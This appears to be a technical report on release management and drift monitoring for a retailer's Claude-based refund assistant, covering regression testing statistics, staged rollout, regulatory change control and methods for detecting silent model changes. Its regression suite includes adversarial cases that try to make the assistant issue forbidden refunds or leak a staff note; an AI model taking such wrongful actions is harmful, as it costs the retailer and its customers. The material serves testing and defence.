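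The incident affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork (a product for office work) and the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit companies use to build their own agents). It did not affect companies that called the model directly through the API. If the retailer had built its assistant on the toolkit and installed every update automatically, the assistant could have become forgetful while its model identifier stayed the same. Using a fixed version of the toolkit and setting the effort explicitly would probably have prevented this. Even without these precautions, the refund function would have rejected late refunds.

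### Do pinned snapshots change silently?

Developers often suspect that a provider has changed a snapshot without telling anyone. The largest body of data on this question comes from Ristea and Mavroudis, who studied `system_fingerprint`, a field that OpenAI returned with each answer. According to OpenAI's documentation, the field identified the configuration of the servers that handled the request.

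Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names from March to May 2026, using one account, temperature zero and a fixed random seed. They collected 11,600 fingerprints for each name. The May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o returned 37 different fingerprints, and the dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 returned 163. The most common fingerprint for each name accounted for no more than 18.8% of its answers.

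If p_j is the share of answers with fingerprint j, two answers picked at random have the same fingerprint with probability

Σ_j p_j² ≤ max_j p_j.

Even for the steadiest name, two randomly chosen answers had different fingerprints at least 81% of the time, so an alarm that went off whenever the fingerprint changed would be useless.

These numbers show that the servers behind a fixed name vary a great deal. They don't show that the weights or the answers changed, because the survey counted fingerprints and didn't compare the text. Ristea and Mavroudis list several possible causes of a new fingerprint, including different weights, serving software or hardware. A large provider updates its many groups of servers at different times, which would be enough to explain the pattern.

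The GPT-4o snapshots from May and November 2024 shared no fingerprints with each other or with any other model name, while the alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 of its 137 with the August snapshot it pointed to. Some overlap would be likely if OpenAI had quietly served one snapshot in place of another, so the lack of overlap is evidence that it didn't. The evidence is weak because OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint field means. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

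Other claims of silent change rest on answers that got worse, and chance can explain many of those. Suppose the retailer runs the same 100 requests in September and October, and the assistant handles each correctly with probability 88% both times. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points,

so a fall from 90 to 85 correct answers is unremarkable. A fall of 20 points would need another explanation, but the retailer still couldn't tell from outside whether the weights or the serving software had changed.

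Proof would require the provider's help. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a design in which the model runs inside protected hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the exact weights and software. They acknowledge that the infrastructure for this doesn't yet exist at commercial scale. A company can get much the same assurance by running an open model on its own servers and recording a hash of the weights and the version of the serving software. It then has to maintain those servers and install security updates itself, which is a lot of work for a retailer whose most important rules are already in the refund function.

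The evidence doesn't show that providers retrain models behind fixed identifiers. But Anthropic itself documents changes in how its models are served, and the retailer should plan for those.

### A release manifest for the refund assistant

The retailer can't freeze every layer, but it can record them all. Its release manifest has one line for each, and every change creates a new release. Here are two releases side by side:

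| Layer | Release 12, September | Release 13, October |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Assistant: `claude-sonnet-5`; claim checker: `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001`; both from Anthropic's API | Same |
| Serving software | No version available; reference test run on 14 September | No version available; reference test run on 5 October |
| Settings | High effort; replies up to 1,000 tokens; API version fixed | Same |
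| System prompt | Version 31 | Version 32, asks for shorter replies |
| Harness | Version 4.2, with exact versions of its libraries and search model | Version 4.3, with new search software |
| Tool definitions | Order lookup, version 5; refund, version 9 | Same |
| Source documents | Register, version 18 | Same |
| Permission rules | Refund rules, version 6 | Same |

The first line lists two models because the retailer uses a second one, Haiku 4.5, to check claims in draft replies. Anthropic says it won't retire Sonnet 5 before 30 June 2027, but it could retire Haiku 4.5 as early as 15 October 2026, so the checker may need replacing sooner. If the retailer replaces the search model listed under the harness, it has to convert every document into vectors again, because vectors from different models are not comparable.

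A version number is reliable only if nobody edits the file behind it, so the retailer should also store a hash of the system prompt, tool definitions and rules. Ristea and Mavroudis point to the same distinction in Git, where someone can move a label such as "release 12" to different code, but an identifier computed from the content always refers to that content.

Suppose that in October the assistant stops telling customers with late returns that staff may consider an exception, and complaints rise. The manifest shows two changed lines, and either change could be the cause. A model told to write less may leave out the sentence about exceptions, or the new search software may have stopped finding the passage that mentions them. To find out which, the retailer can run release 13 on a copy of the system with the old prompt, then with the old harness.

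Sometimes a combination of changes is the cause. Anthropic says its writing instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. With k changed lines, there are 2^k combinations of old and new to test, which is four here but 256 if all eight lines have changed. The retailer can avoid most of this testing by changing one layer at a time.

If no line has changed, the remaining possible causes are the serving software, chance, and the cases themselves. Behaviour can also change on schedule without a new release. For example, when a holiday promotion in the register expires, the assistant starts refusing refunds it allowed the day before. This isn't drift, because somebody chose the change when they entered the end date, but an investigator who looks only for new releases will miss it.

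The manifest helps only if the retailer knows which release handled each conversation, so the harness should record the release number in every log entry. FINOS's *Version (pinning) of the foundational model*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, similarly recommends attaching version information to a model's outputs and regularly auditing which versions are running. It also recommends contracts that let customers keep a version until they are ready to switch. A small retailer is unlikely to get such a contract, because Microsoft doesn't extend retirement dates and OpenAI mentions continued access only through dedicated capacity arranged with its sales team.

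Each model also needs a named person who watches its retirement date. Microsoft Tech Community recommends an explicit owner for the model in every production application, a documented upgrade policy and a tested fallback. On Amazon's service, existing customers may lose access to a model that is due for retirement if they haven't used it for 15 days, so an old snapshot kept only as a fallback could be unavailable when the retailer needs it.

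## Testing and releasing a change

The manifest helps the retailer find the cause of a fault after customers have complained. Testing a change before release can catch a fault before it affects customers. Suppose the retailer traces October's complaints to the request for shorter replies, which led the assistant to leave out the sentence about exceptions. The retailer restores the old system prompt in release 14. But it still wants shorter replies, so it writes a new prompt for release 15 and this time tests it first.

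Before anyone edits the prompt, the person responsible writes down the purpose of the change: the typical reply should fall from 120 words to 70, and refunds, refusals and handovers should go to the same customers as before. Testers can then tell an intended difference from a fault.

Release 15 differs from release 14 only in its system prompt. The retailer tests both on the same day, so that an update to the provider's servers is unlikely to affect only one. If two layers have to change together, for instance when a new model needs a rewritten prompt, the retailer can test combinations of the old and new layers, as it did in October.

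The new version then goes through three stages before every customer gets it:

| Stage | What the new version can affect | What the stage can find |
|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | Copies of the databases and a dummy payment service | Known cases that the change breaks |
| Parallel run | Nothing, although it receives real requests | Problems with requests nobody thought to test |
| Small release | 5% of customers | Problems that depend on how customers respond |

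### Building the regression suite

A regression suite is a fixed set of test cases that a team runs before and after a change to find what the change broke. The retailer's suite has 400 cases.

Most of the test cases come from real requests in the log, with names and card details removed. A random sample would consist mostly of questions about where a parcel is, so the retailer adds extra cases where mistakes are more serious, such as refunds close to the 30-day limit. The score on the suite therefore doesn't estimate how often the assistant succeeds with ordinary customers.

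After each incident, someone adds a test case with the request that caused it, such as the one from the customer who relied on the old help page. The retailer should also test long and interrupted conversations, where faults like Claude Code's harness bug can go unnoticed.

The remaining cases test whether the assistant can be made to do something forbidden, such as refunding a stranger's order, paying into a new bank account or quoting the staff note. A case fails if the model writes the forbidden tool call, even though the refund function would reject it. If only completed refunds counted as failures, the tests would miss a model that had started to attempt wrongful refunds far more often.

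Each case fixes the order record, the documents and the date. Without a fixed date, an order that arrived 12 days ago would be past the 30-day limit within three weeks, and the correct answer would change. A program checks both the outcome and the tool calls that led to it. *AI Assurance*, a testing guide by practitioners (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), points out that an agent can reach the right answer in the wrong way. For example, the assistant might correctly refuse a late refund but accept the customer's delivery date without looking it up.

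The retailer also has to update any test cases affected by a policy change before running the test. If the refund limit rises to 45 days, the correct answer for an order that arrived 41 days ago changes from refusal to refund. The retailer should keep some cases hidden from the people who write the prompts, who might otherwise fit the wording to the test.

### Comparing two versions on 400 cases

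Release 14 passes 376 of the 400 cases (94%) and release 15 passes 368 (92%). The results for each case look like this:

| | Release 15 passes | Release 15 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 14 passes | 356 | 20 | 376 |
| Release 14 fails | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 368 | 32 | 400 |

The change broke 20 cases and fixed 12. The other 368 came out the same under both versions, so they don't help to decide which is better. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the b broken and c fixed cases:

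z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (20 − 12) / √32 ≈ 1.41.

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 16% of the time, or 22% by an exact calculation. The test therefore doesn't establish a decline.

The change in the pass rate isn't statistically significant, but the result doesn't rule out a real fall. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.8. If release 15 really breaks 5% of cases and fixes 3%, the retailer would need about 1,600 cases for an 80% chance of a significant result. A team that treats "not significant" as "safe" can release several slightly worse versions in a row.

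### What the average hides

Somebody should read all 20 broken cases, whatever the test shows. Sorting the results by type of request already reveals a pattern:

| Type of case | Cases | Release 14 passes | Release 15 passes | Broken | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy questions | 220 | 206 | 210 | 4 | 8 |
| Order lookups and eligible refunds | 80 | 75 | 75 | 3 | 3 |
| Possible exceptions | 40 | 38 | 27 | 11 | 0 |
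| Past failures | 30 | 27 | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| Forbidden actions | 30 | 30 | 29 | 1 | 0 |

The new prompt does slightly better on ordinary questions, which make up more than half the suite, but much worse on possible exceptions, where it broke 11 cases and fixed none. Chance would produce a split this uneven about one time in a thousand. Testing five groups separately raises the risk of a false alarm to about 23% if each test uses the usual 5% threshold, but this result is too strong to be a false alarm of that kind. The new prompt has the same fault as the October one.

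In the only failed test of a forbidden action, the model wrote a call to refund $180 for an order that had arrived 41 days earlier. This failure hardly affects the average, but it matters more than several clumsy answers about return postage, and the retailer should find out why it happened before going further.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a three-part method for this problem. "Production contracts" are measurable rules for what the system must do. A regression suite organised by risk category tests each kind of requirement separately. "Compatibility gates" then compare each category's results with its own threshold and send the update to review if any category falls short. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of the tests for database code, format all its structured data correctly and produce no security violations.

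A trial of the method used 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, with each prompt run three to five times by hand in Claude's web interface. Code for authentication and database queries stayed fairly stable across models, while tasks with structured output varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when it should have written Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in data that nobody had requested. Either change could break a program that expects a fixed format, even if the code itself worked.

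In the experiment, different models broke different requirements, but Chishti and colleagues report no pass rates, so readers can't check how much an average would have hidden. They also found that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed one the next, which they interpret as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. One function is weak evidence for that, and elsewhere in the paper they list ordinary randomness as a possible cause of such differences.

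The paper's thresholds are based on intuition, and it leaves better ones to future research. Fixed thresholds are unreliable for categories with few test cases. An unchanged assistant that truly passes 95% of exception cases will still score below 95% on a set of 40 about one time in three. For most categories, the retailer should therefore compare the new version with the old one, and use absolute thresholds only for forbidden actions.

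### When the same case passes and then fails

The new prompt may not have caused all 20 broken cases. If a case passes with probability p under both versions, the old version will pass and the new one fail with probability p(1 − p). Suppose 100 of the 400 cases each pass 80% of the time and the rest always give the same result. Comparing a single run of each version would then show, on average, 16 cases "broken" and 16 "fixed", even if the versions were identical. The retailer can measure this effect by running release 14 twice and comparing the results.

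It can then run each broken case ten more times on both versions. Three of them might come out like this:

| Broken case | Release 14 passes | Release 15 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Late return after a hospital stay: must mention exceptions | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Question about return postage: must give the price | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Demand for a refund after 41 days: must not attempt payment | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

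The first case shows a real fault, and the second looks like chance. Ten runs are too few to judge the third, because release 14 might also attempt the payment once in fifty runs. These counts should leave out the original run. The retailer picked these cases because release 15 had failed them, so including it would make release 15 look worse than it is.

To use repeated runs in the overall comparison, the retailer first calculates the difference d in pass rates for each case. With n cases, an average difference d̄ and a standard deviation s of the differences,

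z = d̄ / (s / √n).

Here n is 400, even if each case ran ten times. Ten runs of one request are much more alike than runs of ten different requests, so counting all 4,000 runs as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is. If the retailer is limited to 4,000 runs, it usually learns more from testing more distinct cases than from repeating each case more often.

### Zero failures in 300 trials

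The retailer now adds a line to the prompt requiring the assistant to mention exceptions whenever it refuses a late return. This becomes release 16, and the exception cases pass again, including the hidden ones. To check for forbidden refunds, the retailer runs 300 different late-refund requests from the log, once each, and the model attempts no payment.

If it attempted one with probability p each time, it would get through 300 independent trials without an attempt with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

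p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The retailer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Even a perfect score on the suite's 30 forbidden cases could only bound the rate at about 10%.

A 1% violation rate would still allow 100 attempts a year if 10,000 customers ask for late refunds. Bounding the rate at 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials, and no number of trials can prove that it is zero. Passing a gate that requires "no violations" therefore shows only that the test found none, so the retailer needs the check in the refund function however well the model does.

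The calculation is also valid only if the trials resemble the requests the assistant will get. Running one message 300 times would show only how the model handles that message. Customers who try different wordings until one works are not a random sample, so the retailer should also have someone attack the assistant.

### Running the new version alongside the old

In a parallel run, the harness sends each real request to both release 14 and release 16. Customers see only the reply from release 14. Release 16 can look up orders, but the harness records its refunds and emails as staged actions and then discards them.

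Suppose the two versions choose different outcomes for 90 of 4,000 messages. Staff can read those 90 and decide which version was right. Running release 14 twice on the same messages might give 60 differences, so most of the 90 could be due to chance. Staff would still want to know if most of the 90 had changed from handovers to refusals.

The method works less well for long conversations. If release 16 asks for a photo of the damaged shoes and release 14 asks for the order number, the customer answers only release 14. The harness can restart release 16 from the real conversation before each new message, but this tests only single replies, not how release 16 would handle the whole conversation. Release 16's refunds are discarded, so it also needs a simulated result to continue. While the run lasts, it roughly doubles the cost of using the model.

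### Releasing to a few customers, then widening or rolling back

Next, 5% of customers get release 16. The harness should choose them at random by customer number, so nobody switches versions mid-dispute. The retailer decides beforehand what will stop the release, such as one wrongly paid refund or a clear drop in handovers for possible exceptions. If nothing stops it, the share rises to 25% and then to 100%. Each stage should last long enough for complaints to arrive, which may take a week or more for refunds.

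A small release limits harm but can miss rare faults. A fault that affects 1% of conversations has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 200 conversations, while one that affects 0.1% has only an 18% chance. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the full release.

Staged release suits changes to how the assistant works but not changes to the refund policy. If the refund limit rises to 45 days, every customer should get it from the date in the register. Giving it to 5% of customers first would treat people with identical orders differently.

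Rolling back means pointing the harness at release 14 again. This takes moments if the retailer has kept everything in that release, including the old search index, and the provider still offers the old model. The harness should also discard or recheck any refunds that release 16 has staged but not yet committed. If the refund policy changed in the meantime, the restored version still has to use the current register. Rollback does not recover money already paid out, so someone has to go through the log to find the affected customers. The retailer should practise all this before it needs to, and have a way to send every request to staff if neither version is safe.

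### Change control for medical devices and banks

Regulators of medical devices and banks worked on how to manage software changes before language models became common. Their rules don't apply to a retailer's assistant, but some of their methods are useful there too.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices agree on future changes with it in advance. According to the summary of the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), such a plan describes the planned modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the application for the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each. The FDA's slides on the proposed contents of these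 plans also list acceptance criteria, which the manufacturer defines beforehand.

A retailer could set out its release criteria on one page. They might let the support team reword replies if the full test suite shows no forbidden action and no drop in any category, but require the head of customer service to approve a new model or a higher refund cap. Setting the criteria before testing makes it harder to explain away a bad result when everyone wants to release.

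The FDA has not settled how to regulate devices built on generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes as neither draft guidance nor policy. According to the summary in Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), such devices can change through their model, prompts, retrieval, guardrails, orchestration or interface, a list that closely resembles the layers of the retailer's manifest. The FDA is considering several kinds of evidence, including a form of parallel run in which the device operates without its output affecting care (National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*).

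In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under the new guidance, banks generally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent need prevents this, they should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. They should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. People with enough expertise, independence and standing to force changes should challenge the model throughout its life.

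This guidance sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative and agentic AI, so it wouldn't cover a bank's version of the refund assistant. One of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), addressed that gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) suggests controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure increase. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text.

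*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. It also says that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary, or if changes to its model, prompts or third-party components alter its behaviour. For the retailer, this means rerunning the suite after each such change and having someone other than the prompt's author read the broken cases. These official documents show what regulators consider good practice, but they don't measure how many faults it prevents.

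### How long to keep an old model

The retailer may want to keep its tested model for as long as the provider allows, because a fixed model gives it a stable baseline and avoids repeated testing. But the model's faults also remain, and a retailer that never upgrades misses the better rule-following that Rabanser and colleagues found in the newest models.

The provider will eventually retire the model anyway. Badagi and colleagues stress that providers, not customers, set the retirement date. Suppose the retailer needs three weeks to test a replacement and adapt the prompt, two weeks for a parallel run and two for a staged release. That takes 49 days, leaving 11 of Anthropic's minimum 60 days' notice to deal with any problems. If the parallel run reveals a serious fault, the retailer probably has to choose between releasing a model it doesn't trust and switching the assistant off. It can't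 roll back to the old model after the retirement date.

A long wait also makes the move harder. The replacement may be several generations newer, and the prompt may contain years of instructions written to correct the old model's tendencies. The new model may follow those instructions too literally or not need them at all, so the team has to revise the prompt and change the model together.

Scheduled upgrades avoid most of these problems. The retailer keeps its model fixed from day to day, but every three or six months it runs the suite on the best available replacement. If the new model does better without breaking anything important, it goes through the parallel run and the staged release. If not, the retailer keeps the old model and tries again at the next date, well before the old model is retired. The retailer can also return to the old model if a release fails, because it is still available.

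The schedule takes staff time even when the retailer decides not to upgrade, and it is too slow for urgent security fixes. It also can't guarantee that a suitable replacement exists. If every candidate handles exceptions badly when the old model is retired, the retailer should send those requests to staff and use the new model for the rest.

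## Detecting drift in a running system

Release tests compare two versions that the retailer knows about, but drift happens unannounced, and the assistant's replies may sound as polite and confident as before. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 53% of 36 public AI incidents as silent, meaning that people discovered them only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. A single independent researcher chose the incidents, so the figure is only a rough guide.

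Suppose a second model, the grader, marks a random sample of the assistant's replies each day. In December, the share that pass falls from 94% to 90%, although the retailer has released nothing new. Different causes leave different traces:

| What may have changed | Signal that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The model service | Fixed test prompts, sent on a schedule |
| The kinds of request | Number of requests of each type |
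| The source documents | Differences between the register and the documents in use |
| The permissions | Differences between current permissions and the release manifest |
| The grader | Replies that people have already checked |

The harness can hash every document in the search index each night and compare the hashes with the register. Every difference should match a change that the document's owner approved. If someone edits the refund policy in place, or the old help page returns to the index, the retailer finds out the next morning.

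Wider permissions are harder to notice from the assistant's behaviour. If someone raises the refund cap from $200 to $2,000, the assistant may answer every test prompt as before, and the change may not show until a customer asks for a large refund. The retailer needs a nightly list of what the assistant can do, including its tools, caps, payment credential, standing approvals and document access. Software compares this list with the manifest and reports any addition. Standing approvals need particular attention because staff add them one at a time and rarely remove them.

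### When customers ask for different things

The pass rate can fall even if the assistant handles every kind of request as well as before. If w_k is the share of requests of type k and p_k is the pass rate for that type, the overall rate is

p = Σ_k w_k p_k.

Suppose the assistant passes 97% of ordinary cases and 70% of possible exceptions. In November, exceptions make up 10% of requests, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 70% ≈ 94%. After the Christmas orders arrive, exceptions make up 25% of requests, and the overall rate falls to about 90%. Rolling back the release would not help, because only the mix of requests has changed. The retailer needs more staff for exceptions, or a better way of handling them.

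An average can also hide a serious fault. If exceptions are 5% of requests and their pass rate falls from 94% to 54%, the overall rate falls by only two points. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild decline confined to one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the decline, but one that pooled all topics never did, even when an expensive grader checked 30% of the items. The retailer should therefore chart each type of request separately and count the requests that fit no existing type.

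### The argument over GPT-4 in 2023

Public concern about changing model services goes back to 2023, when many users thought ChatGPT was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks such as mathematics, programming and sensitive questions, and found large differences. For example, GPT-4 distinguished prime from composite numbers with 84% accuracy in March but was much less accurate in June.

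In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) agreed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but saw no evidence that it had lost any ability. The first version of the study tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The study also counted code as a failure if GPT-4 put formatting marks around it. With the marks removed, GPT-4's score on the programming task rose from 50% in March to 70% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that fine-tuning can cheaply change a model's behaviour while leaving its underlying abilities much the same.

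The formatting marks still mattered to some users. The prompt had asked for code only, and a program that ran GPT-4's output directly would have broken in June even though the code itself was better. Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were improving or declining.

The study compared versions that OpenAI had labelled as different, so it can't show whether a dated snapshot changes. Finding out requires testing the same identifier repeatedly, which is expensive with large test sets. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

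### Comparing token probabilities over time

A cheaper method uses the token probabilities that some providers return with each answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, test an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves a model, as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens.
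2. Repeat the request several times, because the values vary slightly between identical requests, and average the results for each token.
3. Do the same later and calculate the average difference.
4. Check whether the difference is larger than ordinary variation would produce.

If a_i and b_i are the earlier and later averages for token i, and there are m tokens, the difference is

S = (1/m) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|.

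For example, three tokens might have averages of −0.4, −1.5 and −3.0 in the morning and −0.5, −1.3 and −3.3 in the evening. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so S is 0.2. To judge whether this is unusual, the software repeatedly mixes the morning and evening readings, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S. If few random splits give an S of at least 0.2, something has probably changed.

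Chauvin and colleagues tested the token-probability method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with token probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions. The token-probability method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning.

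### What happened at 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's readings with the previous day's, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so this rule misses many changes that the laboratory test would detect. Comparing consecutive days can also miss a change that spreads slowly over several weeks.

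They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download:

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined monitoring time | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 years | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 years | 1 |
| Microsoft Azure | 4 | 1.6 years | 2 |
| Seven others | 152 | 31.5 years | 34 |

Open weights don't guarantee stable service, because each hosting company chooses its own software and hardware and may even substitute another model. But the figure of 34 out of 37 exaggerates the contrast with closed models, because most of the endpoints served open ones. If the first three rows contain only closed models, those endpoints averaged about 0.27 suspected changes a year, compared with 1.1 for the others.

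The result for OpenAI is mildly reassuring about its fixed identifiers. One of the endpoints with no detected change was the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later recorded 129 different server fingerprints in two months. The periods don't overlap, but together the results suggest that a provider can change its servers often without greatly altering the model's output. But detecting no changes in 6.9 years of combined monitoring is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 changes a year per endpoint, by the same calculation as for zero failures in a test. The strict alarm rule could also have missed smaller changes.

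The study doesn't show how often closed models change in general, because it covered only endpoints that return token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. Neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten providers in the study. The retailer's assistant uses Claude through Anthropic's API, so these results are not evidence for or against its stability.

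No provider confirmed any of the changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to the researchers. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

### B3IT and prompts with two likely answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called B3IT that needs only the text of the model's answers. It looks for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. A tiny change to the model can break such a tie, after which the model gives the same answer nearly every time.

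The effect is strongest at low temperature. With scores z₁ and z₂ for two tokens, the first token's probability is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂) / T)).

When the scores are equal, p₁ is 50% at any temperature above zero. If a change to the model raises z₁ by 0.05, p₁ rises to 51% at T = 1 but to 99% at T = 0.01. Even at temperature zero, rounding on the provider's servers can make the winner of a near tie vary between requests.

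To find suitable prompts, B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to record how often each answer normally appears. Later checks send five prompts three times each and compare the answers with the record, using the total variation distance

TV = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|,

where p_i and q_i are the old and new shares of answer i. If two answers each appeared 25 times in the record, and the later check returns the same one three times, TV is 0.5. On one prompt this would happen by chance a quarter of the time. On all five prompts it would happen about once in a thousand checks, which is why using several prompts works better than repeating one.

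In laboratory tests on nine open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. On live endpoints, hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 a year per endpoint, partly because the researchers chose cheap models.

They found usable prompts on up to 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog confirmed only one of these, in which Together AI had started sending requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

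B3IT can miss a fault that affects only some requests. One of Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at its peak. A fault of that size can change the true distribution of answers by a total variation distance of at most 0.16, while the live trial's threshold was a measured distance above 0.5 for at least four days.

The retailer can't use B3IT in this form because recent Claude models accept only the default temperature. Some services also hide the model's reasoning, which contains the first token that B3IT needs.

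### Behavioural fingerprints

A third method works at whatever settings the retailer normally uses. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a monitor that sends a fixed set of prompts many times, 800 short requests in all, and converts each answer into a vector. The collection of vectors is the endpoint's behavioural fingerprint. A few hours later, the monitor takes a new fingerprint and calculates the energy distance for each prompt:

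2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

Here X and X′ are random answers from the old fingerprint, Y and Y′ are random answers from the new one, and E means the average. The formula compares the distance between old and new answers with the variation within each set. If both sets come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero. The monitor adds up the results for all prompts and, as with token probabilities, checks the total by randomly regrouping the answers. It combines evidence from successive fingerprints and raises an alarm when there is enough.

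In controlled tests, the monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the first fingerprint after the change. A reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 hourly fingerprints to detect. The researchers ran these tests on small models they hosted themselves, so the results don't show how quickly the method would detect a subtle change in a large commercial model. Each check also takes 800 requests, compared with 15 for B3IT.

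The monitor found large differences between live services running the same open model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, almost every fingerprint from DeepInfra set off an alarm, while none from Moonshot, the model's developer, did. An endpoint that varies this much needs a wider tolerance, or the retailer will soon ignore its alarms.

### Why a detected change may not matter

When the monitor reported a change at Parasail, another company serving Kimi K2, Parasail confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. The change was real, but that doesn't mean users got worse answers. Tests that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect many changes that no customer would notice.

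These tests can also miss harmful changes. The probability method and B3IT check only the first token, so they may miss a change that makes answers stop too early. A prompt such as "x" can't show whether the model still mentions exceptions when it refuses a late refund. A test sent directly to the model bypasses the retailer's system prompt, search software and tools. Such a test would have found nothing wrong with the model's weights during the Claude Code incident in spring 2026, because the faults were in other layers.

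The retailer therefore needs its own test prompts as well. Each morning it can send 50 cases from the regression suite through the whole deployment, with fixed order records and a dummy payment service. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for comparing consecutive versions of a system, which also works for comparing two days:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)].

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome on day t for request x, such as a refund, a refusal or a handover. If three of the 50 cases change from handover to refusal, D is 6%. As in release tests, running the same cases twice on one day shows how much of the change is due to chance.

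As *RADE* points out, D can't detect a change within one type of outcome. A refusal that no longer mentions exceptions still counts as a refusal, so D would have missed October's fault. Someone also has to check what the replies say. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some test prompts private and replacing them over time, in case a provider adapts to the public ones. This precaution matters more to outside auditors than to a retailer whose provider has no reason to deceive it.

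### When the grader changes

A model that grades the assistant's replies can drift, so the pass rate may fall even if the assistant has not got worse. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of language model versions on grading school essays. Every version change made grading stricter or more lenient, in one case by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

To separate the two causes, the retailer can keep a fixed set of 200 old replies that people have already graded. Suppose the grader passed 188 of them in November and passes 180 in December. The replies haven't changed, so the grader must have become stricter. If it still passes 188 and agrees with the human grades as before, the problem is more likely in the assistant or the requests.

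The grader has to recheck the human-graded set often enough. In one of Li's simulations, an artificially strict grader made the system appear to decline. With 200 human-graded items and a recheck after every fifth new item, the method correctly attributed the decline to the grader in all 60 runs. With only 50 items and a recheck after every twentieth new item, it wrongly attributed the decline to the system in 48 of 60 runs, because the false evidence of a system decline accumulated faster. With the smaller set, the method also detected a real, subtler change of grading model in only 4 of 60 runs.

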